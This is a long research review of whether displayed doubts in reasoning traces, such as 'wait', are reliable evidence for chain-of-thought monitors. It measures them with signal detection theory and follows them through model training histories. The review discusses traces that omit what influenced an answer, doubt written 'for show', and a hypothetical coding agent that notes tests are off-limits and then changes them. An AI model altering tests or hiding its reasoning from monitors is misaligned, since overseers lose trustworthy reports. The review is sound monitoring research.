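# Visible reflection in reasoning traces as evidence for chain-of-thought monitoring

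## What a displayed doubt is, and what a monitor might infer from it

Reasoning models are large language models that write out their working before they give an answer. This working, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, often contains phrases such as "wait", "hmm" or "let me check". In a person's notes, such phrases would mean that the writer had begun to doubt something. People and automated systems that monitor these models read the traces for signs of error or misconduct, and may treat such a phrase as a sign of either. Its value as evidence depends on how often it appears when something is wrong and how often it appears when nothing is.

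Take an invented case. A model has to add three invoices, of 48, 67 and 85 dollars, and writes:

> 48 plus 67 is 105, and 105 plus 85 is 190. Wait, let me check that. 8 and 7 make 15, so 48 plus 67 is 115, not 105. Then 115 plus 85 is 200. The total is 200.

"Wait" and "let me check" are reflection markers: they announce a reconsideration. The passage they open is a displayed doubt, a part of the trace that questions an earlier step or the answer. The term refers to the text only and leaves open what happens inside the model. Here the model also backtracks, which means that it drops an earlier step (the sum of 105) and takes another path. Now suppose that the first sum had been right:

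> 48 plus 67 is 115, and 115 plus 85 is 200. Wait, let me check that. 8 and 7 make 15, carry the one, 115. Yes. The total is 200.

The markers are the same in both cases, so a reader who has only those words cannot tell the cases apart. The reflection that changes 190 to 200 is corrective, and the one that keeps 200 is confirmatory. Citing earlier work, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) note in *Inherited, Not Invented* that most reflections after a first answer are confirmatory.

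Real traces mix the two. *From Emergence to Control* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) includes one in which a model converts the point (0, 3) to polar coordinates. The model sets up the tangent of the angle as 3/0, writes "Wait", notes that division by zero makes no sense, and gets the angle π/2 from the point's position instead. It then writes "wait" twice more, once to picture the point and once to try another approach, and the angle stays at π/2. Zhu and colleagues report that "wait" is the most common reflection marker in the DeepSeek-R1 family of models, and *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that "alternatively" is also frequent.

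### The "aha moment" and the case for reading traces

The word owes its fame to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, described in January 2025. The developers started from a base model, one that had so far only learned to continue text, and trained it by outcome-based reinforcement learning. In this kind of training the reward depends on the final result and ignores the text that led to it. (A format reward of equal weight required only that the working stand between designated tags.) For each question the training program sampled 16 attempts, scored them, and gave attempt *i* an advantage

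A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards,

where r_i is the attempt's own reward. It then made attempts with a positive advantage more probable and the rest less so. The advantage belongs to the attempt as a whole. A "wait" can therefore become more frequent because it caught errors, or merely because it tended to stand in attempts that came out right for other reasons.

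Over the training run, the model's score on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its traces grew longer, and at one point its use of "wait" increased suddenly. DeepSeek-AI called this an "aha moment" and illustrated it with a trace on an equation with nested square roots, in which the model breaks off to write "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the version published in *Nature* in September 2025, kept the example and still interpreted it as a distinct change in how the model reasons, which nobody had taught it. The example shows less than its fame suggests, because the model then returns to the original equation and squares both sides, as it did the first time, and both versions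 end the quotation there without showing whether the answer changed.

The novelty is also in doubt. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) showed on 500 mathematics questions that the base model already wrote "aha" and "wait" before any reinforcement learning. In most of the model families that Kou and colleagues traced, such wording came from earlier training data.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a July 2025 position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and other bodies, argues for monitors, which are automated systems that read a model's trace and flag anything suspicious so that someone can block, replace or examine the response. (Here "monitor" also covers a person doing this job.) The paper gives two reasons to expect monitoring to work. On hard tasks, a model may have to write its reasoning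 down, because in the standard Transformer architecture a long enough chain of dependent steps has to pass through the written text. On easier tasks, the model could do without the text but tends to produce it anyway. The second reason is much weaker, and it is the one that applies to a "wait" written while solving a simple sum.

Korbak and colleagues called the opportunity fragile. More outcome-based training might let the text drift from readable English. Rewards that score the trace directly might make it look better without making it a better record of the model's reasoning. Rewards for pleasing final answers might do the same less directly, since the same weights produce both the trace and the answer. New architectures might reason without text at all. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) concluded much the same, that monitoring is a powerful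 new tool that technical and commercial pressures could take away.

The monitoring successes that Korbak and colleagues cite mostly involve blunt statements of intent, such as "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage". A displayed doubt is more ambiguous, but some systems already act on it. *TrigReason* (2026) divides work between a small reasoning model and a large one, and searches the small model's trace for listed hesitation phrases to detect when that model has run into trouble. The developers drew candidate phrases from 960 mathematics traces and kept those that consistently conveyed hesitation in context. This selection did not test whether the phrases appear more often in traces that are going wrong.

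Reasoning traces should not be taken at face value, because they can omit what influenced the answer. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) describes an experiment by Chen and colleagues (2025), who planted hints in multiple-choice questions. When a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Traces that omitted the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so a trace that looks thorough may still be incomplete. In Young's own test of 12 open-weight models, acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Displayed doubt raises the opposite worry to these omissions, that a trace may express doubt that corresponds to nothing in the model's computation.

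### Informative, used, or for show

A doubt is informative if it appears more often when something is wrong or unsettled than when all is well. Anyone with enough traces and an answer key can check this by counting. A doubt is used if it changes what the model does next. Testing this requires an experiment that removes or alters the passage, or cuts the trace short, and compares the outcomes. A doubt is for show if the model produces it because it looks good to a reader or scores well on a reward. This is a claim about how the model came to write that way, and neither counting doubts nor editing traces is enough on its own to settle it.

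A displayed doubt can be used without being informative or sincere, though people often assume that "real" doubt has all three properties and fake doubt has none. Suppose a teacher gives marks for visible checking, and a pupil writes "let me check" under every sum to collect them. The phrase is for show, and it is uninformative because it appears under right and wrong sums alike. But if the pupil does go over each sum and occasionally finds a slip, the check is still used.

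In language models, displayed doubt can be informative without helping the model much. *Know When to Stop* (2026) counted explicit switches of strategy in mathematics traces, such as "this approach is wrong", and found them 4.1 to 4.3 times more common in traces that ended in a wrong answer, across all the models tested. Some of that gap may come from length, because a longer trace has more room for switches. For two related signals, repeated calculation and self-contradiction, the gap persisted among traces of similar length from a small Nemotron model. Hard problems presumably cause both the switching and the failure, but a monitor can treat a switch as a warning whatever its cause.

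The evidence that models display doubt they do not use comes from forced answering, which means cutting a trace short and making the model answer immediately to see what it would say at that point. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, did this after every sentence in traces from three models on mathematics, logic and science questions. The answer typically settled in a single step, well before the end of the trace. The models went on hedging and rechecking after that step, with almost no effect on the final answer. The researchers had excluded every trace where the model could answer correctly without reasoning, so trivial questions cannot explain this result.

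A recheck that changes nothing may still be informative. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used activation probes, small classifiers trained to read information such as the coming answer from a model's internal activations. On multiple-choice questions, backtracking and sudden realisations appeared almost only in responses where the probe's prediction of the answer shifted substantially. Results were inconsistent on whether the two happened at the same moment in the trace. A "wait" might therefore be a fair sign that the question is unsettled for the model, without reliably marking the sentence where it gets settled.

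Boppana and colleagues also use "performative reasoning" to mean text that reads as deliberation although the model has already settled on an answer internally. The term refers only to the mismatch between text and activations, not to its cause, though "performative" can be misread as "for show". A model could keep rechecking a settled answer simply because the traces it learned from did so.

Comparing the two models in *DeepSeek-R1* helps in judging whether displayed doubt is for show. R1-Zero's reward did not depend on the wording of the trace beyond the tags, so the rise of "wait" cannot have come from a reward for looking careful. The doubt was not necessarily useful, though. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* found more self-reflection in R1-Zero than in its base model, but no dependable link between self-reflection and accuracy. For R1, the successor meant for general use, the developers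 began with thousands of examples of conversational, human-aligned thinking. They added a reward for keeping the trace in one language, and on general prompts a safety reward model scored the reasoning along with the summary. None of these steps rewarded doubt as such, but the wording of the trace could now affect the reward, unlike in R1-Zero.

### Putting a number on a "wait"

Only the question of whether a doubt is informative has a standard arithmetic, which comes from signal detection theory, the study of how well an observer or instrument tells a signal from noise. Kou and colleagues apply it to reflection markers as follows. They take the opening steps of a correct solution and make a copy with one arithmetic error in it. The model continues both versions, and they record whether a marker appears within two sentences. The hit rate is the share of continuations with a marker when there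 is an error, and the false-alarm rate is the share when there is none. Two quantities follow:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Sensitivity, d', measures how well the marker separates errors from correct cases, and is 0 when the marker is equally common in both. The criterion, c, is lower when the marker appears more readily.

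A monitor that has just seen a "wait" also needs the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observation is if there is an error than if there is none. When the observation is that a marker is present, this ratio is the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate. Multiplying the odds of an error before the observation by this ratio gives the odds after it.

Suppose a model makes an error in one of every ten traces and uses "wait" sparingly, in 60% of the traces with an error and 20% of those without. Then z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.20) is −0.84, so d' is about 1.1 and c is about 0.3. The likelihood ratio is 0.60/0.20 = 3, so seeing "wait" raises the odds of an error from 1 to 9 to 3 to 9, and the probability from 10% to 25%. A second invented model makes errors equally often but uses "wait" much more.

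| Invented model | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' | c | Likelihood ratio of a "wait" | Chance of error after a "wait" | Chance of error with no "wait" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparing | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 3.0 | 25% | 5% |
| Free | 0.90 | 0.57 | 1.1 | −0.7 | 1.6 | 15% | 2.5% |

The two models separate errors from correct work equally well, but a "wait" from the model that uses it more freely is much weaker evidence of an error, and the absence of one is stronger evidence that the work is correct. A monitor tuned on one model would therefore misread the other. Which pattern is preferable depends on how disruptive an alarm is. Korbak and colleagues point out that a monitor with many false alarms can still be useful where it is easy to have the model try again.

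*Know When to Stop* reports that strategy switches are 4.1 to 4.3 times as common in wrong traces as in right ones. This ratio is based on the total number of switches, so one trace with ten switches counts as much as ten traces with one each. The likelihood ratio for "this trace contains a switch" could be much lower.

A likelihood ratio also applies only to one hypothesis in one setting. All the measurements above come from mathematics, logic and multiple-choice questions, where "something is wrong" means a wrong step or answer, or a hint that the trace leaves out. A programming agent might instead write "wait, the instructions forbid changing the tests" and then change them. That doubt is about permission, and the model may have made no reasoning mistake. To weigh it as evidence, a monitor would need to know how often such doubts appear in rule-breaking runs and in honest runs, and tests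 with arithmetic errors don't provide either rate.

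## Training histories: where "wait" comes from and how its meaning shifts

The use of "wait" rose suddenly during R1-Zero's training. Reinforcement learning may have taught the model to doubt itself, or it may only have made the model use more often a word it had picked up from earlier training text. The word's origin affects what a monitor can infer from it. If a model came to write "wait" because doing so helped it catch errors, the word is probably related to errors. If it copied the word from other models' traces, the frequency partly reflects the style of those traces, and two models could use it at very different rates while making the same mistakes.

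Kou and colleagues tried to tell these accounts apart by following the word through the training histories of open models. They sampled answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and counted "wait" in any spelling per 1,000 tokens (the word pieces in which models read and write). The rate matters because traces lengthen during training. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, R1-Zero's correct answers averaged 4,965 characters, against 621 for its base model, so a raw count could have risen eightfold with no change of style. DeepSeek's original counts were raw. Kou and colleagues surveyed 120 endpoints (released or final models) and, for some families, also the checkpoints that developers saved during training. They treated any rate below 0.05 per 1,000 tokens, or one "wait" in 20,000 tokens, as near absence.

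### Reinforcement learning rarely produces the word

Zero-RL runs are the informative cases. In these runs, developers apply outcome-based reinforcement learning directly to a base model, without first fine-tuning it on reasoning traces. R1-Zero was trained this way. Kou and colleagues counted 18 such runs that started from a base model that didn't use "wait". The word stayed nearly absent in 17 of them, while accuracy across the 18 rose by a median of 42.9 points. Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model with 32 billion parameters, improved from 10.8% to 91.4% and wrote "wait" four times in about 2.4 million tokens. No other marker replaced it. In the runs that the researchers trained themselves from Qwen2.5-Math, "hmm", "hold on" and "let me check" hardly ever opened a sentence, and "however" accounted for nearly all occurrences of the openers they tracked.

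Those accuracy gains overstate how much reasoning improved without "wait", because part of each gain comes from learning to answer in the expected format. Open-Reasoner-Zero's base model, Qwen2.5-32B, scored 10.8% under that run's prompt template but 50.4% under the settings of another run in the survey. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% on five benchmarks when given only the question, but 0.0% under R1-Zero's template. Still, the run that started at 50.4% reached 83.8% with no "wait" in the sample, and format alone is unlikely to explain that gain.

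The researchers also excluded released models whose accuracy in the survey was less than half the published figure, or that hit the length limit too often. They added the accuracy rule partway through, after some early results came out far too low. This late change would be a concern if the result depended on it, but the count without these exclusions is 22 of 23.

The exception is General-Reasoner, trained from Qwen3-4B-Base. The base model wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens. The trained model wrote it 0.29 times per 1,000 tokens, mostly to open self-corrections such as "Wait, there's a discrepancy here." Kou and colleagues suspect that the word was latent in the base model, since Qwen3's pretraining included a stage with extra reasoning and synthetic data, though it is unclear whether that data contained reasoning traces. With the same recipe, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base ended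 training at 0.04 uses per 1,000 tokens. With a different recipe, the 4-billion-parameter base reached 0.08 partway through training and fell back to 0.03. There are too few runs to separate the effect of the base model from that of the recipe.

### The word comes with the training data

Fine-tuning on reasoning traces, by contrast, usually led models to write "wait". Of 14 models fine-tuned this way from base models that didn't write it, 13 did so afterwards, and the median rate was 3.54 per 1,000 tokens. The comparison is cleanest among models built on the same base, Qwen2.5-32B. Open-Reasoner-Zero and DAPO-Qwen-32B, which were trained with zero-RL, almost never write "wait". DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which was trained on R1's traces, writes it 3.25 times per 1,000 tokens. QwQ-32B, whose reinforcement learning started from an already fine-tuned checkpoint, writes it 4.42 times per 1,000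 tokens.

The fourteenth model, OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, writes "wait" only 0.2 times per 1,000 tokens and opens sentences with "but" and "perhaps" instead. It fails only because Kou and colleagues set the threshold for fine-tuned models at 0.5, ten times the threshold for zero-RL runs. The contrast between the two groups holds if both are given the same threshold. At 0.05, 1 of 18 zero-RL runs and all 14 fine-tuned models would pass, and at 0.5, none of the zero-RL runs and 13 of the fine-tuned models would.

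Fine-tuning can also remove the habit. Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-8B to predict the products of chemical reactions from traces by a larger model, Kimi K3. Before this training, every trace by Qwen3-8B contained a phrase such as "wait" or "alternatively". Afterwards only 13% did, close to the 11% of the teacher's traces. The teacher's rate may have been low because it worked in a short fixed format with the correct product in view. The student couldn't see the correct product at test time and got only 31.0% of the products right, but it rarely expressed doubt. A monitor that took the lack of doubt as a sign of reliability would have done badly with this model.

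OLMo-3 7B's developers published checkpoints from every stage of its training, so we can see more closely when the word "wait" appears. Its mid-training, a stage between general pretraining and the finished base model, used selected data that included reasoning traces.

| Stage of OLMo-3 7B | MATH-500 accuracy | "wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | 0.1% | 0.04 |
| After mid-training | 35.7% | 4.03 |
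| Finished base model | 51.2% | 4.94 |
| After zero-RL (OLMo-3 RL-Zero) | 84.9% | 12.68 |

The rate rose about a hundredfold in mid-training, before any reinforcement learning, though not all of the added occurrences were reflective. A panel of human annotators read 27 occurrences from each stage and judged 2 of the pretraining ones and 15 of the mid-training ones to be reflective. Other base models trained on mixtures containing reasoning data also write "wait" from the start, including MiMo-7B-Base (4.95) and SmolLM3-3B-Base (4.18). So do all four Qwen3.5 base models in the survey, which suggests that base models that don't write the word are becoming rarer.

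All of this evidence is observational. The lineages differ in both data and recipe, and the counts link the word to a training stage but don't identify the documents responsible. Kou and colleagues did not run a direct test, which would repeat OLMo-3's mid-training without the reasoning traces.

### Base models can reconsider without writing "wait"

A model can also reconsider a step without writing "wait", and several studies from 2025 found this behaviour in base models. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), by Essential AI, tested 40 pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-2 on six sets of problems in mathematics, code, logic and general knowledge. The researchers gave each checkpoint a worked solution containing a planted mistake, added "Wait," at the end, and let the model continue. The model reached the right answer at least once in 231 of the 240 combinations of checkpoint and problem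 set. In a harder version, which used the model's own mistakes on questions that every checkpoint of its size had failed, it did so in 154 of 240. One right answer per combination is a low bar, since some of these sets held thousands of problems.

The added "Wait," did part of the work. On one set of school mathematics problems, the researchers also tried no cue at all and the blunter cue "Wait, I made a mistake". Accuracy with the plain "Wait," closely followed the formula

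accuracy = e × B + (1 − e) × A,

where e is the share of continuations that openly acknowledge the mistake, B is accuracy with the blunt cue, and A is the share of correct answers without open acknowledgement when there is no cue. When the model acknowledged the error, it did about as well as when the text told it there was one, and otherwise the "Wait," made little difference. Every solution in the experiment contained a mistake, however, so it cannot show how often a "Wait," would make a model find fault with correct work.

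Models with more pretraining admitted their own mistakes more often, but the link between pretraining and correcting those mistakes was much weaker. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the logarithm of pretraining compute had a correlation of 0.75 with the rate of open acknowledgement, but only 0.26 with accuracy.

These findings are consistent with the word counts because a model can be able to reflect without habitually writing "wait". OLMo-2 checkpoints could often recover after someone else had written "Wait,", yet the finished OLMo-2 7B base writes the word only 0.16 times per 1,000 tokens, and the models fine-tuned from it did not write it at all in the survey by Kou and colleagues. Similarly, Zhu and colleagues found some self-reflection in the pretrained Qwen2.5-1.5B, though far less than in the version fine-tuned on R1's traces. Kou and colleagues also cite *Cognitive Behaviors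 that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) for the view that reflection is latent in pretrained Qwen2.5.

The vocabulary of reflection also differs between model families. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* found "double-check" and "re-examine" mostly in Qwen2.5, "think again" mostly in Llama, and no "re-examine" in the DeepSeek models, and attributed this to differences in pretraining data. A monitor that looks only for "wait" could therefore miss reflection in one family that it would catch in another.

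Models that take images as well as text show a similar pattern. *Advancing Multimodal Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning with Cold Start* (2025) found "aha"-like expressions in Qwen2.5-VL before reinforcement learning. These expressions were about twice as frequent in one of two models trained from it, but accuracy in those cases was slightly lower. *Rethinking RL Scaling for Vision Language Models* (2025) reports one training run in which reflection became more frequent while the accuracy of reflective answers stayed between 20% and 30%.

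The origin of R1-Zero's "wait" is still unsettled. The zero-RL count covers Qwen2.5, Mistral and Qwen3 base models of up to 32 billion parameters, and R1-Zero's base model is about twenty times larger than the largest of them. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* quotes that base model interrupting its work on a question about Pascal's triangle with "Wait, I'm overthinking." But the paper leaves "wait" out of its keyword count because the word produced too many false positives, so it gives no rate to compare with R1-Zero's. Most likely, R1-Zero inherited the word and training made it more frequent, since the base model already used it and the same thing happened in OLMo-3.

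### What reinforcement learning does to an inherited "wait"

During OLMo-3 RL-Zero training, the rate of "wait" rose from 4.9 per 1,000 tokens to a peak of 17.0 at step 1900, then ended at about 12.4. None of the training rewarded the word itself. MiMo-7B was the other base model in the survey that already wrote "wait" and had a released zero-RL version, and its rate rose from 4.95 to 6.62. Results varied when reinforcement learning followed fine-tuning. The rate changed little in the OLMo-3 family, rising from 3.86 to 4.52 in OLMo-3 7B Think and falling from 4.52 to 4.23 in a related 32-billion-parameter model, but it rose from 3.77 to 6.65 in the fine-tuned version of MiMo-7B and from 1.56 to 2.58 in Phi-4-reasoning.

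Such a rise depends on the training recipe. Kou and colleagues trained the same OLMo-3 base for 400 steps with GRPO, the group-based method that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, but without the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. The rate ended at 0.81 times the base's, while the released run had reached 1.58 times by the same step. The rate also depends on the temperature and prompt used to run the finished model. At a lower temperature, which makes token choice less random, the final RL-Zero checkpoint wrote 76.5 instances per 1,000 tokens, compared with 5.1 for the base, and 29.1% of its answers hit the length limit. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, the same model wrote only 0.22 per 1,000 under the official prompt with worked examples, so a threshold set under one prompt and temperature could be useless under another.

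The way the model used "wait" also changed during training. In the base model, 88.9% of occurrences had the form "Wait," with a capital and a comma, but by the end of training only 37.5% did. Chains such as "Wait, wait" almost doubled as a share of occurrences, and sentences opening with the word shrank from 11.8 to 6.1 words. On one problem that the base model, a middle checkpoint and the final model all solved, the word appeared 10, 16 and 36 times respectively, in traces of similar length. The base model wrote "Wait, is that correct?", which questions a result. The final model also wrote "Wait, 2 is 2/1.", which restates something already correct.

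Reinforcement learning can also eliminate "wait". In a preregistered experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 512 correct traces whose sentences opened with "Wait,". The model then used the word 7.52 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of their GRPO recipe, accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%, and "wait" did not appear in about 3 million tokens.

"Wait" disappeared just as completely with a limit of 8,192 tokens and with only finished answers counted, so answer length does not seem to explain the loss. Under the original 3,072-token limit, nearly half of the fine-tuned model's answers had reached the limit and earned no reward, so training favoured shorter answers and might have removed "wait" along with the padding. Kou and colleagues conclude that training penalised the marker itself. In the original setup, however, a parallel run seeded with the neutral opener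 "Next," also lost about 88% of those openers, so some of the loss may reflect how easily training undoes any habit learned from a few hundred traces. The seeded "Wait," also only opened sentences in solutions that were already correct. If it never helped to catch a mistake, dropping it would not have reduced the model's reward.

### Planting an error and watching for the word

If "wait" becomes more frequent, its value as a warning depends on how much of the increase follows mistakes, which the injected-error test of Kou and colleagues measures directly. Suppose the opening steps of a correct solution include the line "12 rows of 14 tiles make 168 tiles". The faulty copy changes 168 to 158 and is otherwise identical. The test compares how often "wait" appears within two sentences after the faulty version (the hit rate) and after the clean one (the false-alarm rate). Both versions come from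 the same problem, so differences in difficulty cannot explain a gap between the two rates, as they could in a comparison of finished traces with right and wrong answers.

| OLMo-3 checkpoint | "wait" after an error | "wait" after a clean prefix | z(hit rate) | z(false-alarm rate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 47.1% | 19.9% | −0.073 | −0.845 |
| End of RL-Zero | 73.7% | 25.4% | 0.634 | −0.662 |

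For the base, sensitivity and criterion are

d' = −0.073 − (−0.845) = 0.77

c = −½ (−0.073 − 0.845) = 0.46

At the end of RL-Zero they are

d' = 0.634 − (−0.662) ≈ 1.29

c = −½ (0.634 − 0.662) = 0.01

Sensitivity is the distance between the two z values, and the criterion, c, is their midpoint with the sign reversed. Both z values rose, so c fell, meaning the model now writes "wait" more readily whether or not there is an error. Sensitivity also rose, because the z value increased by about 0.71 for errors but only 0.18 for clean prefixes. The ratio of hits to false alarms rose from 2.4 to 2.9, so a "wait" from the final model is somewhat stronger evidence of an arithmetic error than one from the base model.

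A plausible reason is that outcome-based training credits a trace as a whole, so a "wait" that leads the model to catch an error earns credit, and so does a harmless one after a correct step. Kou and colleagues had predicted from this mechanism that false alarms would rise and sensitivity would not, as happens in human languages when a frequent word loses its meaning. But sensitivity rose too. This prediction was one of six they had registered, of which three failed, one was inconclusive and two were not tested.

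False alarms, where "wait" appears after a clean prefix, rose by only about a quarter, even though the word became about two and a half times as common per 1,000 tokens. Chains of "wait" may partly explain the gap, since each adds several instances to the count but only one to the test. A monitor that counts every "wait" would therefore overestimate how much more freely the model raises doubts.

Counting only "wait" also worked better than counting any revision marker, including "hmm", "actually" and "but". The wider list had lower sensitivity at both the start (0.57) and the end (1.09), and at the end it gave false alarms on 37.8% of clean prefixes.

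The OLMo-3 models that had gone through fine-tuning first did not clearly show the same shift towards readier use. In OLMo-3 7B Think, c for any marker moved only from −0.14 to −0.19, while d' rose from 0.82 to 1.02. In the 32-billion-parameter model, c moved the other way, from −0.20 to −0.05, and d' fell from 0.97 to 0.86. Each series is a single training run, so some of these differences could be due to chance variation between runs. A monitor therefore needs new measurements for each model.

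The test is easier for the model because the errors are planted. In *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training*, models had more trouble recovering from their own mistakes, so the hit rate for natural errors may well be lower than 73.7%. The planted errors were also all arithmetic errors in English.

### Inserting "Wait," and the trouble with model judges

In another experiment, Kou and colleagues tested whether the word "wait" itself makes a model revise. They cut traces after a correct step, where the model had originally continued without revising, and inserted "Wait,", the neutral "Next,", or one of several other openers. If "Wait," works as an instruction to reconsider, it should produce more revisions than "Next,", even though there is nothing to correct.

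On one measure it did not. A rule-based detector checked whether the continuation gave a new value for the quantity in the last step. At the final RL-Zero checkpoint, such changes were 1.2 percentage points less common after "Wait," than after "Next," (95% confidence interval −4.5 to 2.0). But this null result is very weak evidence, because the detector was almost useless. When a language model checked 50 of the changes the detector had flagged, it confirmed only 5, and the detector had missed all 19 of the revisions that the model judged to be changes of value.

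The other measure used a language model as judge, and it did show an effect. At the final checkpoint, the judge labelled 20.8% of continuations after "Wait," as containing a revision, against 5.5% after "Next,". For the base model, the figures were 11.7% and 5.0%. A second judge found a smaller gap of 6.2 points at the final checkpoint. However, on 40 continuations labelled by human annotators, the first judge identified only 26.8% of the revisions the humans found. Its agreement with them had a kappa of 0.3, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. The researchers call the insertion test inconclusive, which seems right, because it gives only weak evidence that an inserted "Wait," leads to more revision and no good reason to believe that it has no effect.

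Using model judges to track revisions over training caused a bigger problem. Ten annotators with PhD-level training discussed 60 sentences from the OLMo-3 base and a late RL-Zero checkpoint, without knowing which model each came from, and agreed on whether each one revised something. When their labels were weighted to represent all sentences, the share of revisions rose from 1.3% for the base to 15.9% for the late checkpoint. On the same sentences, labels from the main judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, showed the share falling from 26.0% to 12.9%. Labels from the second judge, gpt-oss-20b, also showed a rise, from 1.5% to 12.9%. The size of the rise is uncertain because the human sample was small, with an interval from 4.4% to 36.0% for the late checkpoint. There was also no independent second set of human labels to check the first against.

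Other studies of reflection rely on detection methods that make errors. When the classifier in *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* reported an acknowledged error, it was right 95% to 100% of the time, but it missed between 24% and 39% of those that humans had marked. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, GPT-4o-mini wrongly labelled a solution reflective because the solution tried 496, found that it was not a multiple of 3, and moved on to 492. Keyword matching also wrongly flagged "increase k and check again", which only described the method. The researchers therefore counted a response as reflective only when both methods flagged it.

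The judge that reversed the trend had a respectable kappa of 0.64 on those 60 sentences. Its errors were concentrated in the base model's sentences, where it labeled revisions that the annotators did not, so the pooled kappa did not show that the trend was wrong.

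## Counts from finished traces: what happens after the doubt

The most direct way to learn whether reflection changes an answer is to let a model write undisturbed, record its answer before and after each reflection, and count how often it changed. Researchers can do this only where they have an answer key. The counts below therefore come mostly from competition mathematics, with some from science questions and puzzles, and none from traces in which a model broke a rule.

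### Most rechecks keep the answer

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. They used a language model to go through each trace line by line and record a candidate answer wherever a line answered the question or left only a trivial step. For example, if a problem asks for the remainder when N is divided by 1,000 and a line gives N = 123,456, the candidate answer is 456. They counted the text between consecutive candidates as a reflection and used a rule-based checker to mark each candidate right or wrong.

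A reflection can have five outcomes: a right answer stays right or turns wrong, or a wrong answer stays the same, turns right or changes to a different wrong answer. More than 90% of reflections were confirmatory, leaving a right answer or the same wrong answer in place. Reflections that corrected a wrong answer usually made up less than 2%. The text after the first candidate answer took up 16.8% to 47.8% of a model's tokens (averages elsewhere in the paper imply about 15% to 41%) and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

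The method inflates the confirmatory share somewhat, because the extractor also records plain restatements. A model that writes "so the total is 200" and then "Therefore, 200" has added a confirmatory reflection without expressing any doubt. The count also starts only at the first candidate answer, so if a model corrects an error halfway through its first derivation, the correction isn't counted. Human annotators accepted 94% of the 426 candidates they checked, but they saw only lines that the extractor had picked, so the check doesn't measure how many answers the extractor missed.

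Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, found even less correction when they examined the checks that DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ write after a first answer. R1's checks corrected five wrong answers, and all five corrections concerned formatting. QwQ's checks corrected none and made three right answers wrong. The researchers also sorted the steps of R1's traces into 17 kinds. Most of the reflection was simple monitoring, in which the model checks its work for errors. Steps in which the model worked out why an attempt had failed, or changed its strategy as a result, were much rarer.

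### A perfect checker would mostly confirm too

A confirmatory reflection may be a real check even though it changes nothing, just as a proofreader can check a hundred clean pages without making a correction. How often a check should change something depends on how many errors there are to find, and strong models make few on these problems.

Kang and colleagues' results for Qwen3-8B can be used to calculate what share of reflections would be corrective if the model checked its answers flawlessly. On MATH-500, it gave 6.94 candidate answers per trace, or about 594 reflections per 100 traces if each answer after the first counts as one. Its first answer was wrong in 7.8% of traces. If it had corrected each wrong answer once and left every right answer alone, 7.8 of the 594 reflections, or 1.3%, would have been corrective. The last column of the table gives this percentage for each set.

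| Problem set | Wrong first answers | Wrong final answers | First-answer errors removed (net) | Corrective share under flawless checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 7.8% | 2.6% | 67% | 1.3% |
| AMC | 8.4% | 7.2% | 14% | 1.8% |
| Olympiad Bench | 27.3% | 19.7% | 28% | 5.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 18.3% | 17.9% | 2% | 5.6% |
| AIME 2025 | 32.1% | 29.2% | 9% | 11.8% |

Even a perfect checker would therefore produce a corrective share below 2% on MATH-500. The fourth column is better evidence of weak checking, because it shows that reflection removed hardly any of the many errors on the two AIME sets.

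The 67% for MATH-500 is probably too high. If the extractor mistakes an intermediate result for an answer, the first candidate counts as wrong and the model later seems to correct it. The annotators rejected about 6% of candidates, which is not far below the 7.8% of first answers that counted as wrong. Formatting may contribute as well, as it did in all five of R1's corrections. AIME answers are whole numbers, which leave little room for formatting changes, and the AIME sets show the least repair. (They are also the hardest, so their errors may simply be harder to fix.)

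Another experiment by Kang and colleagues gives a more reliable estimate. They trained a small model to detect candidate answers as Qwen3-8B wrote them, and stopped the reasoning at the first one. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 97.4% to 94.4%, so the error rate rose from 2.6% to 5.6%. Across the five sets, accuracy fell by 3.8 points on average and the model used 29.9% fewer tokens. Some of the loss may come from the detector stopping the reasoning too early. Still, the text after the first answer seems to have prevented roughly half of the errors on MATH-500. An answer that has passed such checks deserves a little more trust than an unchecked one, even though nearly all the checks changed nothing.

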